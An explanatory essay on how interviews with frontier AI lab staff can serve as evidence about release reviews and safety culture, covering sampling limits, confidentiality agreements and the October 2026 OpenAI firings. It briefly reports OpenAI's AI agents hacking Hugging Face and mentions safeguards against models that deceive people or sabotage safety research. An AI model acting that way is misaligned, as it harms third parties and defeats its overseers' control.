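# Interviews with frontier AI developers' staff as evidence about safety practice

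## Semi-structured interviews and safety practice at AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many of them publish policies on how they test a model for dangerous abilities and what they do before releasing it. Outsiders have a harder time finding out whether staff follow those policies, so researchers, journalists and auditors often ask the people who work there. A common method is the semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer prepares a list of topics but can reorder them, reword questions and follow up on answers. When the answers are used as evidence, the interview serves as a measuring instrument, and it has its own sources of error.

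Suppose a company's policy forbids releasing any model before a safety review, and an outsider wants to know whether the company followed this policy for its latest release. It seems like the outsider could look this up.

### Why the public record doesn't settle it

OpenAI has a rule similar to the one in the example. Its Preparedness Framework classes models by the harm they could enable, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that under this policy the company will not release a model it rates "high" risk without first putting safeguards in place. On paper, OpenAI followed this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, that month. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI described this as the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity and wrote that it was activating the corresponding safeguards.

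Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI hadn't followed its framework. The framework also calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and the group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before launch. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". California law bars such companies from making misleading statements about compliance, but that is of limited help when the two sides read the same sentence differently. Part of the dispute is about what people at OpenAI took the rule to mean when they applied it, which can't be learned from the rule's text.

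Sometimes the document is missing. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on "loss of control" dangers. Other subjects barely appear in safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of 12 developers and gave 8 of them 10% or lower on one measure of risk culture, roughly how far a company builds awareness of risk into daily work. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly because its policy provides for interviews with its own engineering teams about early warning signs, so even management seems to need to ask staff about them.

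Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about test results rarely includes the exact test conditions, or enough to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Outsiders can also test the product directly. This is worth doing, but it doesn't show whether the company followed its review process, because a model can behave well without having been reviewed or behave badly after passing.

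Product tests cannot assess a model that the company runs only internally. In July 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought one of OpenAI's internal models appeared to have met the framework's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. He could only ask through the press, where Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying, "Does OpenAI dispute that critical designation?" Decisions to withhold a model can be just as opaque. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that September, the public explanation in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Staff involved in the decision would know who made that judgement and whether anyone argued for launching anyway. Brundage and colleagues accordingly include staff interviews in the access they think auditors need.

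### From topic guide to transcript

In a questionnaire, everyone answers the same fixed questions, so the answers are easy to count, but the designer has to know in advance what is worth asking. Someone who remembers two weeks of testing and someone who remembers a twenty-minute call on launch morning would both answer yes to "Did the last model go through safety review?" In a fully open interview, the interviewee leads the conversation. This may reveal something nobody thought to ask about, but ten such interviews may have no topic in common.

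*How to use and assess qualitative research methods*, a methods paper, describes a semi-structured interview as one in which the interviewer asks open-ended questions from a topic guide, a list of the broad areas to cover, and may skip some of them. *Perspective Mapping*, a tutorial on interviewing, treats the guide as a minimum set of questions in approximate order, with room to explore.

Researchers interview staff instead of watching them work mostly because they can't get access. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use datasets for red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails. They chose interviews partly because industry red teaming often happens in confidential settings. They granted that observation is better at catching skills people don't put into words,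 but their other reason, which would apply even with full access, was that an observer sees what people do and has to guess why. At the labs, the people best placed to observe are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff.

An interview study starts with the interview guide. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of AI use in critical infrastructure, begins with questions about the interviewee's role and its place in the leadership structure. A guide for lab staff could sensibly begin the same way, since the answer shows what the person was in a position to see. For the release question, it might then cover the last launch the person worked on, including who reviewed the model, what was still unfinished when the launch date arrived, and what would have happened if the reviewer had said no. Researchers usually test a guide before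 using it. *Addressing Unmet Medical Needs in Drug Development* piloted its guide on eight colleagues and excluded their answers from the data.

Interview guides also change in use. *Participants' perspective on maintaining behaviour change*, a diabetes-prevention study, used a guide written as "areas to discuss", which the researchers expanded as they went. When participants said they didn't often eat out, the interviewer asked about entertaining and visiting friends, which broadened the topic and gave the interviewer another chance to explore it. The same approach should work at an AI lab. If an engineer says the team never skips a review, the interviewer can still ask about reviews that were shortened or finished after the launch.

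Such a follow-up question, called a probe, asks for more detail, an example, a reason or a contrast. Interviewers can prepare some probes in advance, like "Can you describe this in more detail?" from *Experiences With a Novel Micro-Choice-Based Concentrated Group Intervention*, another diabetes study. Probes are the main reason for having a live interviewer, but they carry risks. One is an interviewer effect, a change in the answers caused by who asks, on whose behalf, or how. Another is selective follow-up, where researchers put further questions only to people whose first answers pointed to one conclusion. This can bias the results even when each question is fair.

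For the red-teaming study, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues listed 107 suitable people from public datasets and papers, invited 76 and interviewed 22. Before each interview, they read the person's publications and tailored the questions to that work, to "reduce idealized recall", the habit of remembering one's work as tidier than it was. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the researchers recorded them with permission. Two researchers attended every interview, labelled passages of the first few transcripts separately, then merged their labels and worked through the rest. They finished with 47 detailed labels under 21 broader ones. The researchers did a lot of sorting to reduce about 18 hours of interviews to the few dozen sentences that readers see.

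The study is careful, but it provides limited evidence about frontier labs. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people in industry whom the researchers invited agreed to talk.

### Safety practice and safety culture

Safety practice is what staff actually do to find, judge and reduce a model's risks, including how they decide on a release. In the running example, it covers the reading of test results, the review meeting, and any argument over the launch date.

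Safety culture is harder to define. Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded on 26 April 1986. That August, Soviet experts presented a report on the accident in Vienna to the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agreed account, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), introduced the term "safety culture" without defining it. By 1992 the group attributed the accident to a deficient safety culture at the plant and throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organisations.

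*Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance", ahead of everything else. By that definition, a badly run plant has no safety culture. For studying AI labs, it is more useful to define the term neutrally, as the shared habits and assumptions that shape how much weight people give to safety when it competes with other aims. Every company then has a safety culture, and the question is what it's like.

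The IAEA's group of nuclear experts reasoned that attitudes are intangible, so an assessor has to judge them by tangible signs, and that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. They also predicted that the industry would respond to a description of good practice by saying "But this is what we do already". The same response is familiar from corporate safety policies. It may partly reflect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's employer look good, though many of the people who say it surely believe it. To address this, the group added an appendix of detailed questions for organisations to examine themselves with, and warned against using it as a yes/no checklist.

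*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on industrial disasters to AI, cautions against treating safety culture as a component a company can install. People's views about which safety actions are legitimate reveal the culture, for instance whether they think a junior operator may override a senior one. For the release review, this means asking whether a junior evaluator could have delayed the launch without losing standing in the company. No system card covers this, but an evaluator can at least tell an interviewer whether they would have tried.

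The difference between stated and practised norms matters when interpreting interview answers. A stated norm is the rule an organisation writes down or its staff recite, and a practised norm is the rule people follow in practice. Schein (2014), writing on safety culture for the IAEA, gives the example of hospital doctors who knew when they should wash their hands but often didn't. When someone finally asked them sincerely why, they cited inconvenience and lost time, and hospitals installed more convenient places to wash.

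Tacit knowledge is what people know and use in their work but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. An experienced evaluator might look at a set of test results and sense that something is wrong well before they can say what. If a decision to delay a launch was based on that sense, an interviewer can miss the reason for the delay even when the evaluator is trying to help.

### Five kinds of claim

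*How to use and assess qualitative research methods* states that interviews give insight into experiences, opinions and motivations, "as opposed to facts or behaviours". Taken literally, that would rule out using interviews to answer the release question, which is about a fact. This seems too strict, since courts regularly establish facts from testimony. But the warning still matters, because an interviewee can make very different kinds of claim in one conversation and is better placed to make some than others.

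| Claim | Example question | What the interviewee can know at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule is | What has to happen before a model goes out? | The rule as they learned and understood it |
| What happened in one decision | Did the latest model pass its review before launch? | The parts they attended or handled |
| What usually happens | How often does a launch go ahead with the review unfinished? | The cases they worked on |
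| What staff believe | Would the review stop a dangerous model? | Their own belief, not their colleagues' |
| How they justify it | Why was it all right to launch at that point? | The reasons they would give now |

The written policy is better evidence of a rule's wording than anyone's memory. Interviews are useful when the wording doesn't settle what the rule requires, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. If five people who applied the rule each explain what they thought it required, their answers are good evidence of how the company interpreted it, or that it had no single interpretation. Even "release" can be unclear. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* discusses an episode in which someone at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Staff could honestly disagree about whether a partner's trial counts as a release.

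What interviewees can report about a single decision depends heavily on which parts of it they witnessed. In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had once falsely said that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviews models before release. Murati knew first-hand what Altman had said, but knew only second-hand what the lawyers had decided until checking with the general counsel, Jason Kwon. Murati then made sure that the model went through the board anyway. (The last detail comes from AI Directory, a summary site, so it deserves less weight.) Altman later rebutted the testimony against him in court (Fortune, 2026), and Murati now runs another AI company. If Murati's account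 is right, a board member who saw only the review would have truthfully told an interviewer that the model had been through it, and the interviewer would not have learned about the attempt to bypass the board.

Senior people may also have only second-hand knowledge of safety practice. According to the New Yorker's account, as relayed in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Altman told OpenAI's board of directors in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. A researcher who interviewed a director before Toner checked might have got a sincere but wrong answer. Toner's check is an example of corroboration, which means comparing what someone says with records, observation or other witnesses.

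Few people can speak first-hand about the highest-level decisions. According to Fortune (2025), the safety committee on OpenAI's board had four members in late 2025, and its chair, Zico Kolter, was to have access to the information the for-profit board receives about safety decisions. Most of the company's engineers will not have seen this information, but they can describe the tests they ran and the message announcing the result.

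People who describe what usually happens are estimating, even though it feels to them like first-hand knowledge. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes Murati describing Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". As chief technology officer, she would have seen many such conversations, so her estimate has some basis, but the ones that went smoothly are easier to forget. Interviewers get better evidence by asking about each of the last three launches in turn than by asking about the general pattern.

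Interviewees are the best available source on their own beliefs and justifications, but not on other people's. If ten engineers say that "everyone here" trusts the review, that is evidence of what those ten believe about their colleagues. Hindsight can also affect the reasons people give, since a manager who explains in September why it was fine to launch in June already knows how the launch turned out.

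## Interviews with lab staff so far

Since 2023, researchers have interviewed lab staff several times, mostly about how fast AI will advance and how staff use it in their own work. Published studies that ask frontier-lab staff directly about safety decisions, such as whether a model passed its review before launch, seem very rare. The existing studies are still useful because they show who agrees to talk to an outsider and what kinds of claims the answers can support. A few also briefly discuss safety practice.

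### Twenty-five researchers on self-improving AI

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. The worry is that each generation of AI would build a better one in less time, until people were no longer needed.

The researchers invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier lab at the time and four had worked at one before. The rest were nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits.

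Field and colleagues recruited interviewees in three ways. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which researchers ask each interviewee to suggest others. Snowball sampling tends to select like-minded people, so the interviewers asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. This is a sensible precaution, but it only reaches dissenters the interviewees know.

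Interviewees could skip questions and review their quotes before publication. This probably made lab staff more willing to take part. The review also let them soften what they had said, and readers can't tell whether anyone did.

Field alone labelled the recurring ideas in the transcripts, so nobody measured how often a second reader would have chosen the same labels. To count how many people took each position, the researchers gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, one anonymised transcript at a time and asked it to classify the person's view, with an option for no clear position.

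Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. Sixteen transcripts also contained technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people held both views. These findings are evidence about what the interviewees believe, which they are well placed to report.

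Only three of the 25 interviewees raised the concern closest to release decisions, that commercial pressure would push companies to use such systems quickly at the expense of safety. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), an interview study of AI safety experts, explains that if three people mention something in semi-structured interviews, at least three people hold the view and consider it important enough to bring up. The other 22 may also have been worried about commercial pressure but never got onto the subject.

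The researchers also asked whether companies would release AI systems that could greatly speed up AI research, or keep them internal. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. Those who expected internal use mostly pointed to competitive advantage and to scarce computing power, which a company could use for its own research instead of for customers. The main argument for public release was that companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

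The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. The rest of the paper doesn't explain this number, and even adding the six mixed answers to the ten gives only 16, so 10 out of 20 is the safer figure to cite. Either way, the question was hypothetical and about organisations in general, so the answers show what researchers expected in 2025, not what any lab had decided.

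Field and colleagues asked interviewees whether they and their coworkers talked regularly about AI automating AI research. All the interviewees at frontier companies reported regular internal discussions and said these were encouraged. The finding closest to safety practice came from one who said that leaders "talk openly about them, and bring them up on their own". This is first-hand evidence about what usually happens, because the interviewee had heard the leaders talk.

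It doesn't show what those leaders do when a launch date is close. The interviewers had a follow-up question on whether people treated the discussions as thought experiments or as serious planning, which is what an outsider would most want to know, but the paper doesn't break down the answers.

In August 2026 Field described the same interviews in an essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, and made some claims stronger than they were in the paper. Field (2026) writes that interviewees "universally agreed" that the government and public needed to see more of what AI companies are doing, whereas in the paper almost all of them favoured transparency measures. Field also writes that the interviewees agreed that recursive improvement is possible, but the paper reports that two clearly dismissed the idea. The paper is therefore the better source to cite for these interviews.

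The essay usefully proposes that the US government run a standing programme of anonymised interviews with researchers at the top companies. Officials could then learn what researchers expect without depending on company statements.

### What 20 out of 25 can mean

Of the 25 participants, 20 saw automated AI research as a top risk, but the share among leading AI researchers could be higher or lower than 80%, because 157 of the people invited did not take part. Someone who finds the topic silly has little reason to sit for an hour-long interview, which would make the 80% figure too high. But a lab employee who is very worried might also be very careful about speaking to outsiders, which would make it too low. We can't tell from the interviews which effect is larger.

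One way to deal with this is to assume nothing at all about the missing people. If none of the 157 shares the view, the share among everyone invited is 20 out of 182, or 11%. If all of them share it, the share is 177 out of 182, or 97%. More generally, if researchers invite $N$ people, interview $n$ and find $k$ who hold a view, then

$$\frac{k}{N} \;\le\; \text{share among those invited} \;\le\; \frac{k + (N-n)}{N}.$$

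The gap between the two limits is $(N-n)/N$, the proportion of people who didn't take part. Here it is 86 percentage points. Better questions or more careful reading of the transcripts can't narrow it. To reduce it to ten points, the researchers would have needed 164 of the 182 people to take part.

The values between these wide limits are not necessarily equally likely. For a majority of the invited researchers to hold the view, 72 of the 157 who weren't interviewed (about 46%) would have to share it. That seems quite plausible, since 80% of those interviewed did. But this is a judgement about people nobody interviewed, and anyone who relies on it should say so.

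The calculation also covers only the 182 people invited. The researchers looked for people who had published on self-improving AI or related work, or whom others recommended as having thought about it. Applying the result to lab staff in general requires the further assumption that the people invited are representative of them.

Larger numbers can have the same problem. Field mentions an open statement in which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, warned that the companies "could be close to automating AI research". This is strong evidence that the concern isn't confined to a few people, but it doesn't show what share of employees hold it, because that would require knowing how many saw the statement and decided not to sign.

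Whether it matters that some staff declined to be interviewed depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. "Most evaluators think the release review is a formality" is a claim about a share of staff, so the answers of those who declined could overturn it. But one credible person who was there can establish that at least one model launched before its review was finished, however many colleagues refused an interview. A study that collects the reasons staff give for shortening a review doesn't need to estimate a share either, as long as it doesn't rank the reasons by how common they are.

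Most of what Field and colleagues report is of this last kind. They say they make no definitive claims about consensus, and their list of arguments for keeping models internal would stand even if all 157 missing people disagreed with it. Their comparison of labs with universities is less secure. They found that frontier-lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This is a claim about how common each view is in two populations, and it rests on interviews with seven current lab researchers and nine academics. It might well be true, but a larger study is needed to confirm it.

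### Other studies of forecasts and daily work

The earlier interview studies of AI researchers are smaller. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Three of them worked or had recently worked at large industry labs. The interviews began with the participants' daily work, and the answers were concrete. One person described painstakingly keeping a spreadsheet to organise training jobs. Such answers are first-hand evidence of what usually happens, and a study of safety practice could also start by asking about daily work.

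Owen also asked for predictions about automation, which are evidence only of what interviewees believed at the time. In 2024, one interviewee described a productivity gain of 20–50% as an extremely optimistic upper limit for the following five years. About a year later, engineers and researchers at Anthropic reported an average gain of 50% in their own work.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by Jared Leibowich and colleagues, reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whom the interviewers contacted through their own professional networks. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster.

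These are beliefs about an imaginary company, so they aren't evidence of how a real one makes decisions. Before asking about progress in general, the interviewers had each person pick a real project that had lasted at least a month and estimate how much faster it would have gone. That part of the interview was well designed, because it gave the person something specific to reason from and the interviewer something to ask about.

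McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, because many of their ideas existed only in their heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs". These interviews also support claims about what the experts believe. Non-response clearly affected the content of the interviews. McLean approached people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential AI safety organisation, but none were available. Many of the interviewees criticised MIRI, and McLean had little chance to include its side. The same could easily happen at a lab if the evaluators agree to interviews and the managers who overruled them don't.

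Another problem with recruiting through acquaintances is that several studies may draw on the same circle. Krueger, who co-wrote the 2026 study, was one of McLean's interviewees. Owen, Forethought, and Field and colleagues all recruited partly through people they knew, and none names the interviewees, so a reader can't tell whether the same lab researcher appears in two or three of the studies. Agreement among these three studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent samples would be.

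Two studies from inside labs look more closely at ordinary practice. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten Google colleagues for 30 minutes each. The ten worked with the data that Google uses to train and test language models, and they included specialists in abuse and in unsafe content. All ten named data quality as a challenge and checked it by looking at examples in a spreadsheet. One would read "the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle". Another, who worked on refining models, said that modellers assume the data team has fixed everything unless the trained model looks wrong.

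These are first-hand claims about what usually happens, the sort of detail that a company's safety policy leaves out. A third interviewee, who worked on data infrastructure, said that various teams build parts of the training data, which "get added and nobody really reviews it because you can't". This claim is more serious but deserves somewhat less weight, because it covers other teams' work and the interviewee may not know about every check they make.

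In Qian and colleagues' study, the interviewees stressed that looking through spreadsheets was their own habit and not best practice, and suggested that other people probably used more sophisticated tools. Since all ten had the same habit, they seem to have been wrong about each other. If the interviewers had asked only how people at Google check data, they might have heard about a more careful process than any of the ten used.

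The largest of these studies is *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published in December 2025. That August, Anthropic researchers surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with Claude. About half of the survey responses came from posts in internal chat channels, and the rest came from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. By the calculation above, that response rate leaves a gap of 69 points, even though colleagues sent the messages.

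The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, and Anthropic acknowledges that this favours people with strong opinions about Claude. The answers weren't anonymous, and the first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name. The company warned that employees might therefore have exaggerated the benefits of its product. It also analysed 200,000 records of staff using Claude Code, its coding tool, and found a similar shift towards harder tasks with less human input.

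The study is evidence of how staff usually work with Claude. On average they used it in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. The study addresses safety only indirectly. Some employees worried that getting less practice at writing code would make them worse at supervising the code Claude wrote. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way" that someone less experienced might not have recognised as a problem. The method isn't limited to coding, and a company could use it to interview 53 people about its release reviews.

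### What journalists' sources add

Journalists ask about safety decisions, often while people are still arguing about them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, is based on "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all.

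The academic studies contain nothing this current or sensitive. Mills also asked the companies to respond, which academic interviewers rarely do. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security work. An outsider could try to check both claims.

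But the report gives much less information about its sample. Some of the sources work outside the two companies, and Mills doesn't say how many, how the sources were found or how many people declined to talk. Without the number of people approached, readers can't calculate even a range as wide as 11% to 97%. The main claim is also partly second-hand, because the sources were describing what many other employees believe. Some employees did speak for themselves, and they are the best source for their own fear that executives would choose profits over safety.

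The Axios report seems to conflict with the 2025 interviews. Researchers at frontier labs told Field and colleagues that their leaders were aware of the risks and talked about them openly, while several of the employees who spoke to Axios felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both accounts could be accurate, since they are more than a year apart and a leader can talk openly about a risk but still underestimate it.

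The two methods also attract different people. Worried employees have more reason to contact a reporter, while contented ones may be more willing to give a recorded academic interview. Nobody can tell from these two sources whether opinion inside the labs changed or different people were speaking.

The forecasts about internal models are easier to compare with later events. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep their most useful research models to themselves, mainly for commercial reasons. If Mills's sources are right, the labs have held back their strongest models, but largely because they have struggled to make them safe enough.

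Other reports agree with Axios's. In September, Huo (2026) reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that researchers who spoke to NPR thought the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. This adds some support, although the same anonymous sources may have spoken to both outlets.

Numbers from such reports can change quickly as other outlets repeat them. Two days after the Axios story, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) described the sources as "more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees", omitting the sources outside the companies. Its subheading attributed the complaint about out-of-touch bosses to 24 sources, whereas Mills had attributed it only to "multiple" employees. Someone who read only the Novara article would think that two dozen staff had criticised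 their own executives, which Axios never reported.

### How many interviews are enough

In a survey with random sampling, more answers mean a smaller margin of error. Interview researchers usually ask instead whether another interview would still turn up anything new. They use the term "saturation" for the point where new interviews stop adding themes.

Qian and colleagues treated a theme as saturated if it appeared in at least three of their ten transcripts. This is a reasonable way to filter out one-off remarks, but repetition doesn't show that an eleventh interview would have added nothing. A more direct check is to record how many new themes each interview produces and stop after several in a row produce none.

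Saturation applies only to the kind of people interviewed. All 11 current and former lab employees in the study by Field and colleagues were research scientists. If asked about release reviews, 11 research scientists might start repeating each other's answers after six or seven interviews, but the people who run the reviews or set the launch date could still give a completely different account.

A small sample of interviews can easily miss a problem. Suppose one in ten employees at a lab has seen a model launch with its review unfinished. If an interviewer picks seven employees at random, the chance of reaching at least one of these witnesses is $1 - 0.9^7$, or about 52%. Raising the chance to 95% takes 29 interviews, even if every witness is willing to talk about it. So if seven employees say they have never seen a model launch this way, that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

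Interviewers can do much better by choosing people deliberately than by picking them at random. Some qualitative researchers judge sample size by information power, meaning how much the interviewees can tell them about the exact question. A study needs fewer people if its question is narrow, the interviewees are close to the subject and the conversations are detailed, and more if it covers several companies or compares groups. Three people who attended the latest model's review meeting would be more useful than 25 researchers from across the industry for finding out whether the model passed its review before launch. But they would be nearly useless for finding out how far staff at several labs trust their reviews.

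## What staff are free to say

A staff member who attended the latest model's review meeting and is willing to talk may still be unable to answer an interviewer's main question. Lab staff usually sign confidentiality agreements that forbid them to share non-public information, which would probably include the fact that a model launched with an unfinished review. They can often say that they distrust the review, but not describe the meeting that led them to that view.

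Secrecy inside a company also limits what staff know. If only the people working on a model can see its test results, their colleagues can't report them. When one of those colleagues says they never heard of any trouble with a launch, the interviewer needs to ask whether anyone would have told them.

### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of a company, even criticism based on public facts. In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign one that lasted for life, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. He stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article calling for stronger whistleblower law. After press coverage,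 OpenAI said it wouldn't take equity from people who hadn't signed.

People who signed the agreement also couldn't say that it existed. An interviewer who spoke to former OpenAI staff in 2023 and heard few complaints couldn't tell whether they were content or bound by contract. Confidentiality agreements block good news as well as bad, since staff can't describe even a review that went well, but a non-disparagement agreement blocks only criticism. It therefore makes sense to ask every former employee whether an agreement limits what they can say, though some may not be free to answer.

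In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn". According to Sayidali and colleagues, they objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up about the risks they saw. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. OpenAI's retreat on equity solved neither problem. California has since partly addressed both, but staff still have money at stake even without a special clause, because employees who lose their jobs normally lose their unvested shares.

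### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), a company spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

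The dispute is partly about an incident that summer, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Balesni had helped investigate the hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports what the three fired employees wrote afterwards. Balesni said OpenAI explained in the exit call that it no longer trusted someone who was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave, and only verbally, was "the way I communicated with METR". Wang said the reason OpenAI gave was accessing an executive's email, and added that the access dated from earlier work and that the IT department hadn't removed it when asked. None of the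 three agreed to an interview with NPR, so the public has their prepared statements but no answers to follow-up questions.

OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

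Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

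An outsider can't judge the firings without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have been enforcing a real rule against people who thought these conversations were part of their job. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, described a similar dispute. He said the main official reason for his firing was a document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback.

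Korbak's case matters most for interviewers, because OpenAI had given Korbak the job of dealing with METR. If Korbak's account is right, an employee can have permission to talk to outsiders and still lose their job over how they do it. Staff who read about this may become more careful even in interviews their employer has approved.

How cautious staff are depends on what they believe happened, whoever is right. Wang warned those still at OpenAI: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". This is a prediction from one side of a dispute, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on staff. Some staff clearly kept talking, since Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for its late-November report on unreleased models, but those sources were anonymous. A research team that was recruiting lab staff both before and after October could compare how many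 agreed to take part in each period.

The reports about phones also affect how researchers should contact people. Encryption protects messages from interception, but not from an employer who looks at the phone. Disappearing messages limit what the employer can read, but using them may look suspicious.

### Open dissent that autumn

In the same weeks, other lab researchers criticised their employers in public and kept their jobs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of top researchers who often challenged executives and influenced company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still there endorsed the concerns.

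Curi attributes this freedom to a shortage of talent. Competition for the best researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies' rules on posting online are loose. This protection is unlikely to extend to everyone. A junior evaluator who needs the job, or whose visa depends on it, has much less leverage than a famous scientist, but may well know more about how a particular release review went.

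The dissenters also mostly voiced opinions, for instance that the industry should slow down. OpenAI says it dismissed the three employees over how they handled information. A company can tolerate a lot of criticism and still punish anyone who reveals what happened in a meeting. If the labs work this way, outsiders will hear a lot about what staff believe but little about individual decisions.

Accounts of individual decisions do sometimes become public. In their letter, House Democrats cite a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly defended the quick pace of testing by pointing to the release schedule. The lawmakers say OpenAI didn't mention these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter in August.

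### What whistleblower law protects

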